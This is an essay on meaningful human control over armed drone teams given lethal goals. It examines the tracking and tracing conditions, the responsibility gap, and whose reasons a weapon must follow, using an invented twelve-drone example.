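# Meaningful human control over drone teams given lethal goals: the tracking and tracing conditions

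## Delegating a lethal task to a drone team

Meaningful human control over a weapon is control that keeps people morally responsible for what the weapon does. The phrase comes up in the debate about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Diplomats at the United Nations have discussed these weapons for more than ten years, and many accept that people must keep some control over them, but they have not settled what that control consists of. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires the weapon system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who understood, or could understand, both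 its capabilities and their own responsibility.

A hard case for the tracking and tracing conditions is a single operator who gives a team of armed drones an objective and leaves the machines to search, choose targets and strike.

### Goals and plays

Engineers have worked on this kind of delegation since at least 2002. In *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002) wrote that one unmanned aircraft over Afghanistan fully occupied four or five controllers. They were working for a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that aimed to have one person control five or more armed aircraft in a realistic simulation. Nobody can steer five aircraft by joystick at once, so they borrowed a method from team sports. A captain calls a play rather than directing every movement. The play sets a goal and a range of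 acceptable behaviour for each player, and the players adapt it to what happens on the field.

A play for drones is a named, pre-designed team task that an operator calls up, adjusts and starts. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype in which the operator picks "Airfield Denial" from a menu of three missions. The software already holds a model of such a mission, in which the aircraft fly in, attack and fly out, and may need to suppress air defences first. The operator must supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, and can either specify everything else, including the formation and the route, or leave it to a planning program. As few as five selections were enough to produce a workable plan for several aircraft.

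That prototype still took orders in the form of plans. Miller lists five things that a supervisor can give a subordinate: a goal, a plan, actions or states to avoid, actions or states to achieve along the way, and a policy, meaning a scale of better and worse outcomes. A subordinate given a plan must follow it whatever the result, while one given a goal must reach it by any means available or report that they cannot. "Fly an airfield-denial mission" is a plan and "destroy that airfield" is a goal. Miller thought that the prototype needed only modest changes to accept goals.

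Goal-based delegation means giving machines an objective and limits and letting their software select the steps. A lethal play is a play in which the drones may kill people without a further human decision on each strike. Authorization is the operator's or commander's act of starting a lethal play with its limits set.

One alternative is for a person to approve each strike. In an example from a 2011 British doctrine note, an unmanned aircraft searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. According to the note, which Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) quotes, it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data. That may be right technically, since the change removes only a request and a reply. But the last human judgement would then be about a category of vehicle, possibly before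 anyone has found one, rather than about a particular vehicle at a particular moment.

A play does not require this step. Miller and colleagues say the supervisor can make the subordinate check in before specific actions. They add that the more authority the supervisor gives away, the more work the supervisor saves. That is the reason to expect supervisors to drop the check-ins.

### An example

In this invented case, one operator authorizes a team of twelve armed drones to destroy mobile missile launchers in an area of 10 km by 10 km. Each drone destroys itself when it strikes. The authorization lasts 40 minutes. The operator has marked three protected sites on the map, and no drone may strike within 300 m of any of them. After launch, the drones need no further approval to strike. The operator can recall them only while the radio link holds.

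| Decision | If the operator approved each strike | In the lethal play |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and class of target | Operator | Operator |
| Area, time limit, exclusions | Operator | Operator |
| Search pattern | Drones | Drones |
| Whether this vehicle is a launcher | Drones propose, operator confirms | Drones |
| Which drone takes which launcher | Drones propose, operator confirms | Drones |
| Moment of attack | Operator | Drones |
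| Calling a strike off | Operator, by withholding approval | Operator, while the link holds |

The last row leaves out a large difference in what happens when the link fails. If the operator has to approve each strike, the failure prevents any strike. During the lethal play, the strikes go ahead and the operator has no way to stop them.

If the operator marks each protected site as a point, the three circles together cover about 0.85 square kilometres, less than 1% of the area. Elsewhere, the safety of anyone who is not near a launcher depends on the drones' ability to recognise one. In forty minutes, a lorry at 30 km an hour covers 20 km, twice the width of the box, so the vehicles and people in the area at the end may not be the ones that were there when the operator looked.

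This scale is realistic. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, a US Air Force project of the time, as a turbine-powered munition that would search 33 square miles (about 85 square kilometres) for targets such as air-defence missile systems and armour, and select its own warhead setting.

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, consists of the treaty and customary rules on how war may be fought. Three of these rules come up throughout the debate.

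- **Distinction:** attackers must direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** attackers must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precaution:** those who plan or decide on an attack must verify the target, choose means and methods that spare civilians as far as feasible, and call the attack off if it proves unlawful.

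### The responsibility gap

Suppose one of the twelve drones strikes a lorry carrying a long steel pipe because its software has misclassified the lorry as a launcher, and the driver dies. The operator never saw the lorry, and the manufacturer built what the customer ordered, so it is not obvious who should be held accountable for the death.

Matthias named this difficulty in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the ordinary rule that the operator is responsible for what a machine does while it works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible when it doesn't. The rule is fair because the operating manual describes what the machine will do, which gives the operator control of it. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes.

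The rule fails when neither party can predict the machine. Matthias's example is a vehicle on Mars that steers using stored images of terrain it has crossed and estimates of how hard each crossing was. It falls into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on data it gathered after landing. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be fairly held responsible for them. He calls this the responsibility gap.

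Matthias's argument relies on learning after deployment, so a military buyer could narrow the gap by insisting that the drones' software stay fixed from the factory to the strike, but this probably would not close it. Matthias also points out that people can judge a neural network only by testing it with inputs and observing the outputs; they cannot inspect what it has stored or failed to store. A manual for a launcher-recognising network could therefore include its trial results, but not a list of the objects it will take for launchers.

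Matthias says that for accidents such as a lost Mars vehicle, society accepts the loss and blames no one. Sparrow argues that this is unacceptable in war. He thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because an army that kills people without anyone being answerable treats them like vermin, and because the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who decided and why. He allows for the occasional accident, but objects to a weapon whose nature makes it typically impossible to find a responsible person.

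Sparrow imagines an aircraft under the direction of a sophisticated artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. He then goes through the candidates for blame:

- The programmers may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets. And if the system learns from experience, they could neither predict nor control what it went on to do.
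- The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending it, as an officer does who orders long-range artillery fire. But a shell that lands off target has not selected anything. If the machine really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them, and it is unfair to punish the officer for the result.
- The machine cannot be responsible unless people could punish it, and punishment makes no sense for something that cannot suffer.

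So the use of such a weapon is unfair either to the people it may kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

Sparrow's argument does not fully apply to the twelve drones. He is writing about machines that form and revise something like beliefs and values, and he grants that the autonomous weapons that existed when he wrote were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. The drones in the example choose which vehicle to hit but not what kind of target, so their operator seems more like the artillery officer. But the artillery officer knows roughly where the shells will fall, while the operator of the lethal play knows only that up to twelve strikes will fall somewhere in 100 square kilometres.

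Sparrow expects that requiring human approval for every strike will work for a while and then be abandoned. He argues that combat will move too fast for a person to decide in time, and that an enemy will jam or destroy the vulnerable radio link that carries the approvals early on. Once one army can operate without the link, its rivals will have a strong reason to do the same.

### How the phrase arose

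Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that campaigns on weapons, coined the phrase as "meaningful human control over individual attacks". It had used the phrase by April 2013, in the policy paper that shares Sparrow's title and quotes the British doctrine note. The group argued there that it is clearly not enough for humans to set a weapon's parameters, and that nobody envisages a weapon for which no human sets any. It asked for adequate information about the target area and about why a specific object has come up as a target, for a positive human action that starts the attack, and for people who are accountable for the outcome. The operator in the example performs the positive action but learns nothing before the strike about why a specific vehicle was selected.

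A later background paper by Article 36 (2016) bases the phrase "meaningful human control" on two premises. A machine that applies force without any human control is broadly unacceptable, and a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without clearly understanding what is going on, is not substantively in control. "Meaningful" refers to a threshold above both cases, which the group deliberately left for states to define. The paper also states that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer time of independent operation mean less human control, which bears directly on a lethal play.

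The phrase spread quickly to academic work, an open letter from artificial intelligence researchers and states' speeches at the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Denmark, for instance, declared that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control. As the phrase spread, it tended to lose the qualifier specifying what humans should control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that without this qualifier a reader cannot tell whether the control is supposed to be over weapon systems, their critical functions or individual attacks. The answer matters a good deal for the twelve drones because their operator starts the system, limits it and may be able to recall it, but makes no decision about any single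 strike.

No agreed definition followed. The UN's group of governmental experts reported in 2018 that "meaningful human control" and "human judgment" both needed further elaboration (quoted in Devitt, 2021, *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*). In November 2026 the states in the Convention gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, although 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

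### Why a human in the loop is not enough

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a human "in the loop", so that the weapon cannot fire until a person acts, is not enough to make control meaningful. The person can influence some parts of the process but not the parts that matter more morally. Or the person may lack the information or the options to make a difference, as when the task consists in "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on" (a line they take from Horowitz and Scharre, two writers on military technology). Even a real and intentional contribution may fall short if the person is not in a position to understand what the system can do or cannot respond properly under the circumstances.

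The United States has used nearly the same example for a different purpose. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) reproduces a statement in which the US delegation told the UN experts that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgment. The delegation added that automation can itself be a way to put human judgment into effect.

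If the button-presser is not in control, approving each strike does not guarantee meaningful human control, and a lethal play does not lack such control merely because it omits the approvals. An operator who spends an hour on the target class, the map and the exclusions may have thought harder about the killing than one who approves twelve strikes in twelve seconds, though the hour may still not be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a highly autonomous system is compatible with human control and responsibility, provided that it meets their conditions. The remaining questions are whether the operator's lethal play for the twelve drones can meet both the tracking and the tracing condition, and whether the conditions add anything to existing standards. Those standards are the law of armed conflict and, for American forces, the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that Department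 of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires.

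## Where the tracking and tracing conditions come from

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from a theory of when people are responsible for everyday actions, not from the law of war. They extended it to actions that people carry out through machines. The tracking condition comes from one half of that theory and the tracing condition from the other. They changed both halves, and some of the changes matter for the operator of the twelve drones.

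### Why a compatibilist theory

Everything people do has causes, such as their genes, their upbringing and the state of their brain. Incompatibilists believe nobody can be responsible for an action that such causes fully explain. Some of them, the libertarians, conclude that humans must have a special power to decide independently of these causes. Others, the free will sceptics, think nobody has this power and nobody is ever responsible for anything. Compatibilists believe a person can be responsible for an action even if such causes fully explain it.

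This dispute becomes practical once a machine makes part of a decision. If responsibility comes from a power that only humans have, a decision made by a machine may seem to have no responsible author. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that this idea often lies behind the claim that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves, however well they work. Compatibilists do not have to accept it, because they ask what kind of process led to an action, and a process that includes a machine might be of the right kind. Free will scepticism would not help, because sceptics do not hold anyone responsible even for a rifle shot.

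That makes compatibilism useful here, but it is no reason to think compatibilism is true. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take no side in the general debate and call the theory they use a promising starting point. Libertarians may also object to delegation less than the contrast suggests. They can at least hold an operator responsible for freely authorizing a lethal play.

Early compatibilists, such as Hobbes and Hume, thought that people are responsible for whatever comes from their own desires and intentions rather than from outside force. But someone with a serious mental disorder may act on their own desires without being responsible, so present-day compatibilists also require a capacity for rational control. For example, nobody forces the reflexive button-presser to act, but they press the button without reasoning about the target.

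### Guidance control

Fischer (1999), in *The Value of Moral Responsibility*, distinguishes two kinds of control. A person has regulative control when they have a real alternative, and guidance control when they guide their behaviour in the way that people do when they act freely, whether or not they have an alternative. Suppose a guest stays at a party because she is enjoying it, unaware that someone has locked the only door. She could not have left, but staying was still her own doing. Fischer holds that responsibility requires guidance control but not regulative control.

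Losing the radio link, and with it the ability to recall the drones, does not by itself end the operator's responsibility. The operator has lost regulative control but may still have guidance control, depending on the process that produces the strikes. The link may still matter to that process, because the operator's later reasons reach the drones through it.

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a 1998 book chapter, Fischer and Ravizza say that, to a first approximation, a person has guidance control of an action if it comes from "the agent's own, weakly reasons-responsive mechanism". The mechanism is the process that leads to the action, such as careful deliberation or a craving.

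The process responds to reasons if it can recognise a strong reason to act or refrain, and can bring the person to follow it, in a broad enough range of circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an agoraphobic person who could rescue someone in the street without serious risk. The agoraphobic person accepts that they ought to help, but the phobia stops them from going out. Brain lesions, addiction, coercive threats and potent drugs (if the person is not to blame for taking them) can excuse people on similar grounds. In each case, moral reasons either never reach the process that drives the behaviour or have too little effect on it.

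In the finished theory, the process has to be "moderately" responsive, which means that the person must recognise reasons, including moral ones, in an understandable pattern of situations and act on them in at least one of those situations. This low threshold makes sense for people, because someone who regularly sees what they ought to do and nearly always does something else is weak or wicked, and a good theory would not excuse them.

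Ownership deals with a different kind of case. After brainwashing or subliminal persuasion, a person may weigh reasons perfectly well, but with a process that somebody else has installed. To make the process their own, the person must take responsibility for it, which requires that:

- they see that their decisions have effects in the world;
- they see that others may react to them morally because of those effects, for example by blaming them;
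- they hold both views on the basis of appropriate evidence.

This usually happens without any formal act. Fischer, in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, describes it as the gradual result of moral education, in which people learn that their choices make a difference and that they can fairly be praised and blamed.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate ownership with someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. Because this person knows the coin is random and chose to rely on it, they must accept that others will hold them accountable for the result, even though a coin responds to no reasons at all. The example implies, though the paper does not draw this conclusion, that a weapon can fail the tracking condition without creating a responsibility gap. An operator who knows that the drones are bad at recognising launchers, and launches them anyway, is answerable for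 the lorry driver's death.

### From reason-responsiveness to tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to say when a machine responds to reasons. Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as true belief held on good grounds, and Nozick was reacting to cases in which that is not enough. In one such case, a viewer watching a Wimbledon final goes to the kitchen for coffee when Federer is about to beat Nadal. Rain stops play, and the BBC shows last year's final, which Federer also won against Nadal. The viewer comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, switches off and concludes that he is this year's champion. Later, play resumes and Federer does win.

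The viewer's belief is true and reasonable, but it is not knowledge. According to Nozick, this is because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. A belief is knowledge only if it follows the facts, or "tracks" them in Nozick's term, as the mercury in a thermometer follows the temperature.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the idea to a soldier who uses some method, such as a drone's camera and recognition software, to find out whether children are present at a target. The method tracks the presence of children if two conditionals hold:

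- If no children were present and the soldier used the method, it would not indicate children.
- If children were present and the soldier used the method, it would indicate children.

These conditionals are subjunctive, meaning they describe what would happen. The "if–then" of formal logic is too weak here because it counts as true whenever the "if" part is false. By that standard, "if children are present, it detects them" is true of a blind drone that has never been near a child. The subjunctive version is false of that drone, because the drone would miss the children if they were there.

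If the first conditional fails, the attacker gives up a lawful strike for no reason, and if the second fails, children may die. No recognition software satisfies either conditional every time, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require it to. They accept probabilistic systems and say that people may need to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose, but they do not propose a number. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti 2026) adapts the two conditions to scientists' use of machine learning. Ratti finds it unclear whether the original account treats control as all-or-nothing or as a matter of degree. If control comes in degrees, somebody has to decide how much of it is required before drones may kill people.

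The tracking condition has two parts. The system has to keep its users' beliefs in line with the morally relevant facts, and it has to track their moral reasons and put them into effect. In the paper's example, the people at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives rather than children, and the soldiers could in principle attack them lawfully. The soldiers' reasons change, so the system's behaviour has to change too. A drone could fail either part separately. It might detect every child in view but have no instruction to take children into account, or it might have orders to hold fire near children but be unable to detect them under a tarpaulin.

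According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), a system tracks a reason exactly when a change in that reason would change what the system does. The behaviour also has to change in the right way, since a drone that flew in circles whenever it saw a child would react to the child without respecting any reason.

A system under meaningful human control must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that this holds however many models, devices or layers of software separate a person from the final effects. They say the system does not need a general capacity for moral understanding. They require the relevant reasons to be human but do not specify whose.

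The tracking condition is stricter than the test for people. A person who would act on a moral reason in just one situation out of many can count as moderately responsive to reasons. A weapon that regularly detected children but held its fire only once would not meet the tracking condition. The difference seems right because society can blame a person who recognizes a moral reason and ignores it, but blaming a drone achieves nothing.

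*Meaningful human control* (2021), a later paper that turns the two conditions into guidance for developers, leaves the words "demonstrably and verifiably" out of its version. Without them, a weapon that happened to respond correctly would qualify even if nobody could show that it did. A good record does not show that a system responds to the right things. In an example retold by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a machine-learning system learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs and went on to sort new photographs well. But most of the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, and the system was only detecting snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

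To track wolves, the system would have to tell wolves from huskies against many backgrounds, including ones it had not encountered before. Likewise, it would have to tell a launcher from a lorry carrying a steel pipe. Software that had learned to look for a long cylinder on a large vehicle might pass every trial in which launchers were the only vehicles of that shape, then mistake the lorry for a launcher on a road used to transport building supplies.

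Ratti gives a medical version, in which a neural network sorts scans into cancer and no cancer using non-medical information that got into the images by mistake. Scientists find such errors hard to anticipate because what the network relies on often matches no human concept. Ratti concludes that tracking fails here because nobody can establish that the outputs respond to the right standards. If that is correct, a buyer who wants a weapon to pass the tracking condition has to know what the software responds to, as well as how often it is right.

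Tracking also depends on who is using the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a cockpit gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than the tank holds. The gauge tracks the fuel level for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that hasn't been told. Similarly, a drone team might track the relevant facts for an operator who has seen its trial results, but not for a replacement who hasn't.

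### From ownership to tracing

In debates about free will, tracing deals with people who were not in control when they caused harm. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving properly by the time they crash, but they are still responsible because they chose to drink knowing they would drive. If someone else had drugged the driver's tea or tampered with the brakes, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

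Tracing is separate from ownership. Taylor (2010) explains in *Moral Responsibility and Subverting Causes* that guidance control is a theory of direct responsibility, meaning responsibility that does not lead back to an earlier action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven combine the two ideas, using tracing to connect a harm back to a person and ownership to specify what that person has to understand.

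They also have to extend tracing from the drunk driver, who is one person, to weapons, which involve many people and some intelligent machinery. Their model is an airline pilot whose aircraft has a collision-avoidance system, which swerves the aircraft away when another comes too close. Pilots normally defer to the system in a split-second emergency, but they can override it, for instance when the other pilot has obviously overridden theirs. The pilot's responsibility begins before take-off, when they should check that the cockpit will allow them to do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have made this check and did not may be responsible for a later collision, even if the system left them no way to avoid it at the time.

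But a pilot cannot check everything, and has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them failed in their duty and the pilot did nothing wrong, that person may be responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that users of such systems have a duty to check them, and designers have a duty not to make this impossible or unduly difficult. An operator of armed drones would have the same duty to check before authorizing a play, and the control software's designers would have a duty to make the drones' limits visible.

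The tracing condition requires that the system's actions lead back to a proper moral understanding on the part of at least one person who designs or interacts with the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that this person:

- (a) "understands or is in the position to understand the capabilities of the system", as well as what using it might do in the world; and
- (b) understands, or is similarly placed to understand, that "others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them" on account of the system's effects and their own role.

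The same person has to meet both (a) and (b). An engineer who knows the drones' limits but feels no responsibility for their use does not satisfy the condition, nor does a commander who accepts responsibility but misjudges what the drones can do.

Sub-condition (b) is close to the second belief in the theory of ownership, but the tracing condition differs from that theory in other ways. People who own their decision process actually see its effects and the reactions these may provoke, whereas tracing only requires that someone be in a position to understand them. Tracing has no separate requirement of appropriate evidence, and the person who understands no longer has to be the person who acts. As worded, the tracing condition could hold for the twelve drones if an engineer at the manufacturer met both parts and the operator met neither, which may surprise people who picture a responsible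 commander. A further difficulty is whether such an engineer could have foreseen a particular strike.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare the actions of a system that fails the tracing condition to those of a brainwashed person. The behaviour may respond to somebody's reasons, but it does not come from someone who understands and endorses it.

They also want tracing to ensure that people along the chain are able and motivated to prevent the harm, as well as to identify a culprit. This is a demanding goal for a theory developed around blame. *Responsibility beyond Control*, a chapter that builds on the same theory, notes that most of the philosophical literature on control and responsibility is about responsibility for what has already happened. A condition for deciding who is to blame and who is excused after a strike may not be the best description of what an operator needs beforehand.

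### From one mind to a system

Guidance control is about one person's mind. To apply it to an operator, some software and twelve aircraft, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on the extended-mind thesis of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, which holds that a person's thinking can take place partly outside the head. They argue that if minds can extend into objects, control over actions can too. Their argument depends on whether autonomous weapons count as part of the mechanism through which people decide and act. If they do, the two requirements of guidance control can apply to people and weapons together.

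The "if" is easier to accept for some objects than for drones. A notebook that a man with a failing memory consults all day is plausibly part of how he makes decisions, since he writes the entries, reads them and acts on them. But once the link to the drones fails, they collect information that the operator never sees and act on it themselves. Using them then looks more like sending out a subordinate than consulting a notebook, and people don't generally consider a subordinate part of the commander's mind.

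A reader who rejects the extension cannot derive the tracking condition from guidance control. The operator would have guidance control over the authorization but not over the strikes, however well the drones responded to reasons. Tracking could still be required of the operator, because it is reckless to release a lethal system whose behaviour does not vary with the morally relevant facts. But it would then be a rule for using weapons responsibly, not part of what it means to control them.

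The tracing condition would hardly change without the idea that a machine can be part of its user's mind. A drunk driver's responsibility traces back through a period when the driver had very little control, whether or not the car counts as part of the driver's mind.

One can also keep most of the framework on a weaker assumption. The tracking condition applies to a "decision-making system", which includes the human operators and their interfaces as well as the weapon. People already judge whether a court or a company responds to reasons without asking where anyone's mind ends, and they could judge a drone unit in the same way. But this judgment would not identify which member of the unit is responsible, so the tracing condition would have to do that alone.

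### What the authors conclude about weapons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions for meaningful human control, but don't claim that they are jointly sufficient. Meaningful human control is itself necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. They give the example of a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of armed conflict and uses it for an unlawful attack. In their view, the commander has control and is guilty. Both conditions hold because the weapon responds to the commander's bad reasons and the attack can be traced to someone who understood it.

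They thought that the robots of 2018 could not follow the reasoning that the law requires about military necessity, distinction and proportionality, or adjust to everything that matters morally on a battlefield. In their view, a weapon able to start an attack without human supervision in an unstructured environment would therefore not be under meaningful human control.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude, however, that highly autonomous weapons might remain under meaningful human control in the future, given a series of technical and institutional advances and if armies use them only for the right kind of operation. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, holds that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda argues that commanders keep enough control if they follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, before deployment. Santoni de Sio and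 van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can be in control from a distance in space and time, but they disagree that current procedures will be enough for every future weapon, partly because they doubt that commanders will understand the systems well enough.

Part of that restriction could come from the surroundings rather than the software. They point out that a self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control on a road that keeps cyclists away from it. The military equivalent would be to confine a weapon to places where it will not meet situations it cannot handle. In a footnote, they allow that some defensive systems may be both fully autonomous and under meaningful human control.

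## Whose reasons a weapon must follow

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons a weapon must respond to, and people in an army often want different things. The operator may want to finish quickly while the commander wants to keep a road open, and the law may forbid a strike that would suit them both. A drone team cannot follow all of these at once. Baum and colleagues think the substance of meaningful control depends on whose reasons a system should track, and which of those reasons.

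### Which people count

According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a system can be under meaningful human control even if it does not always follow its operator's reasons, as long as it sufficiently follows the relevant reasons of other people involved, such as designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers.

Suppose the commander had locked the exclusion zones around the three protected sites, and the operator ordered a strike on a launcher 200 m from one of the sites. If the drones held their fire, they would be following the commander's reasons instead of the operator's, and few people would say that humans had lost control.

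Several people already share control over conventional weapons. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the target, and relies on other people to have chosen it and estimated the civilian harm before take-off. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* applies the point to an autonomous weapon whose strike kills six noncombatants. It argues that asking only whether the operator had control is a mistake, because the designers, the developers and the campaign planner who authorized the weapon for that environment also matter.

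But the more people whose reasons count, the harder it is for a weapon to fail the tracking condition. Suppose an engineer at the manufacturer had reasons for choosing the confidence score above which a drone treats a vehicle as a launcher, and the drones apply that score correctly. If following the engineer's reasons is enough, almost any weapon that works as its maker intended will pass.

### Proximal and distal reasons

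Even one person can have several reasons for the same act. Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio studied this in dual-mode cars, which a person can drive or hand over to software. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, quotes their example of a car that steers right. The driver may be steering right to leave the motorway, to get home, and to go to bed early so that she works well the next day.

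Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place such reasons on a scale. Proximal reasons, such as a driver's intention to steer right, are usually simpler and closer in time to the action. Distal reasons, such as the driver's plan to get home safely, are further away and more general. Values and the norms of institutions are further along the scale than the driver's own plans. The scale ranks reasons but does not measure the distance between them.

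A system can follow proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to follow distal ones. Baum and colleagues describe a car that slows, merges and gives way whenever it should, yet does not serve the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly.

The same can happen with the twelve drones. Suppose their software has a fast setting, in which a drone strikes as soon as it classifies a vehicle as a launcher, and a cautious setting, in which a second drone must first look at the vehicle from another side. The second look takes 90 seconds. The rules of engagement, a military authority's orders about when its forces may use force, require the second look. The operator chooses the fast setting anyway because launchers move away soon after firing.

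The drones now do exactly what the operator wants at that moment, but they no longer follow the rules of engagement. They may not even follow the operator's distal reasons. The operator presumably doesn't want to kill the driver of a lorry carrying a steel pipe, and a second look might have saved him.

Some distal reasons become visible only over many actions. Baum and colleagues imagine software that manages a professor's diary. It has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, but over a week it turns away mostly students, because their requests tend to come at short notice. The professor is committed to supervising students and would reject that pattern if she saw it. Similarly, twelve strikes might each do acceptable damage but together close every bridge that ambulances use. Drones that assess each strike separately cannot respond to a commander's wish to keep a crossing open.

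Designers could turn the scale into a software rule that makes the drones follow the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. Under this rule, the drones would reject the fast setting. But distal reasons are not always better. A commander's long-term plan might be to terrorise a town, while an operator who sees a family in the street has a proximal reason to hold fire, and the rule would make the drones ignore the operator. Designers can use the scale to find conflicts between reasons, but not to decide which reason the drones should follow.

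### Reasons that move people and reasons that ought to

Veluwenkamp draws a different distinction, between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is what someone acts on, and many philosophers consider it a combination of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of an action, usually a fact. Someone who carries an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason to carry it but no normative reason.

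According to Veluwenkamp, people can be wrong about their reasons by getting the facts wrong or by misjudging what the facts count in favour of. An operator who chooses the fast setting might wrongly believe that no civilian vehicles use the roads in the area, or might know about the lorries but wrongly think that speed matters more. Drones that track motivating reasons would strike quickly in both cases.

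This distinction is independent of the proximal–distal scale, since a long-term plan can be as mistaken as a momentary intention. The rules of engagement can be mistaken too. If they allowed strikes on any large vehicle after dark, drones that obeyed them would follow the authority's motivating reasons but could still kill people without a good reason.

Veluwenkamp observes that writers who turn the tracking condition into design requirements usually have motivating reasons in mind. Steven Umbrello, for example, counts "objectives, programs and strategies" as reasons. Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake because the condition comes from Fischer and Ravizza's theory, which excuses addicts. An addict has motivating reasons, namely a desire for the drug and a belief that taking it will satisfy the desire, but cannot respond to the good reasons to stop. If responding to motivating reasons were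 enough for control, the addict would have control.

The argument is convincing if the tracking condition derives from guidance control. Readers who instead see tracking as a rule against recklessness should also favour normative reasons, because the recklessness lies in ignoring the people who are actually there.

Tracking normative reasons can require speed as well as caution. If a launcher is raising its missile towards a city, a 90-second delay could lead to many deaths, and the operator's wish for speed matches a strong normative reason. If the launcher is parked and empty, taking the second look does little harm. Neither setting tracks these reasons if it stays the same throughout the mission, so the drones would have to tell the two situations apart and act differently in each.

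### The commander who knows

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of a commander who knowingly breaks the law shows how much the choice between these readings matters. They hold that her weapon satisfies the tracking condition, even though she knows it cannot comply with the law. It does not respond to much of its surroundings, but it does respond to the features she wants it to.

Suppose the weapon attacks any large vehicle, and she sends it into a town where enemy lorries are parked among civilian ones.

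| Reasons the weapon must follow | Does it satisfy tracking? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The commander's intention for this attack | Yes | It attacks where and when she wants |
| The commander's wider aims | Yes | The attack brings the advantage she is after |
| The designer's, if the designer meant it for empty desert | No | It attacks in the town just as it would in the desert |
| Those of the states that made the law | No | It would attack in the same way however many civilians were there |
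| Those that ought to guide the commander | No | The presence of civilians makes no difference to it |

There is a good case that the commander controlled the weapon. She chose a tool whose effects she understood and got the result she wanted. People would normally say that a poisoner controls the poison. Calling the weapon uncontrolled might also make a deliberate crime sound like an accident.

But this answer has the odd consequence that a commander could bring an indiscriminate weapon under meaningful human control by no longer caring whom it kills. If a commander who wanted to obey the law used the same weapon in the same town, it would fail the tracking condition, because it would not respond to her concern for civilians. The answer also fits badly with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's judgement that the robots of 2018 would probably fail the condition, partly because they could not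 follow legal reasoning. The law requires that reasoning regardless of what the user wants.

Veluwenkamp's reading implies that the unlawful commander's weapon is not under meaningful human control. She is still responsible for the attack, because she knew what the weapon would do and chose to use it, and the attack can be traced to her under the tracing condition. Her decision also came from a process that could recognise the case against the attack, which is enough for blame.

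Veluwenkamp reaches a similar division of labour for a different reason. According to classical utilitarianism, everyone has the same moral reasons, so a fact that counts against a strike counts against it equally for the operator, the designer and the legislator. We therefore cannot tell which of them is responsible from the drones' response to that fact. Veluwenkamp considers several solutions and prefers to let tracing alone determine who is responsible.

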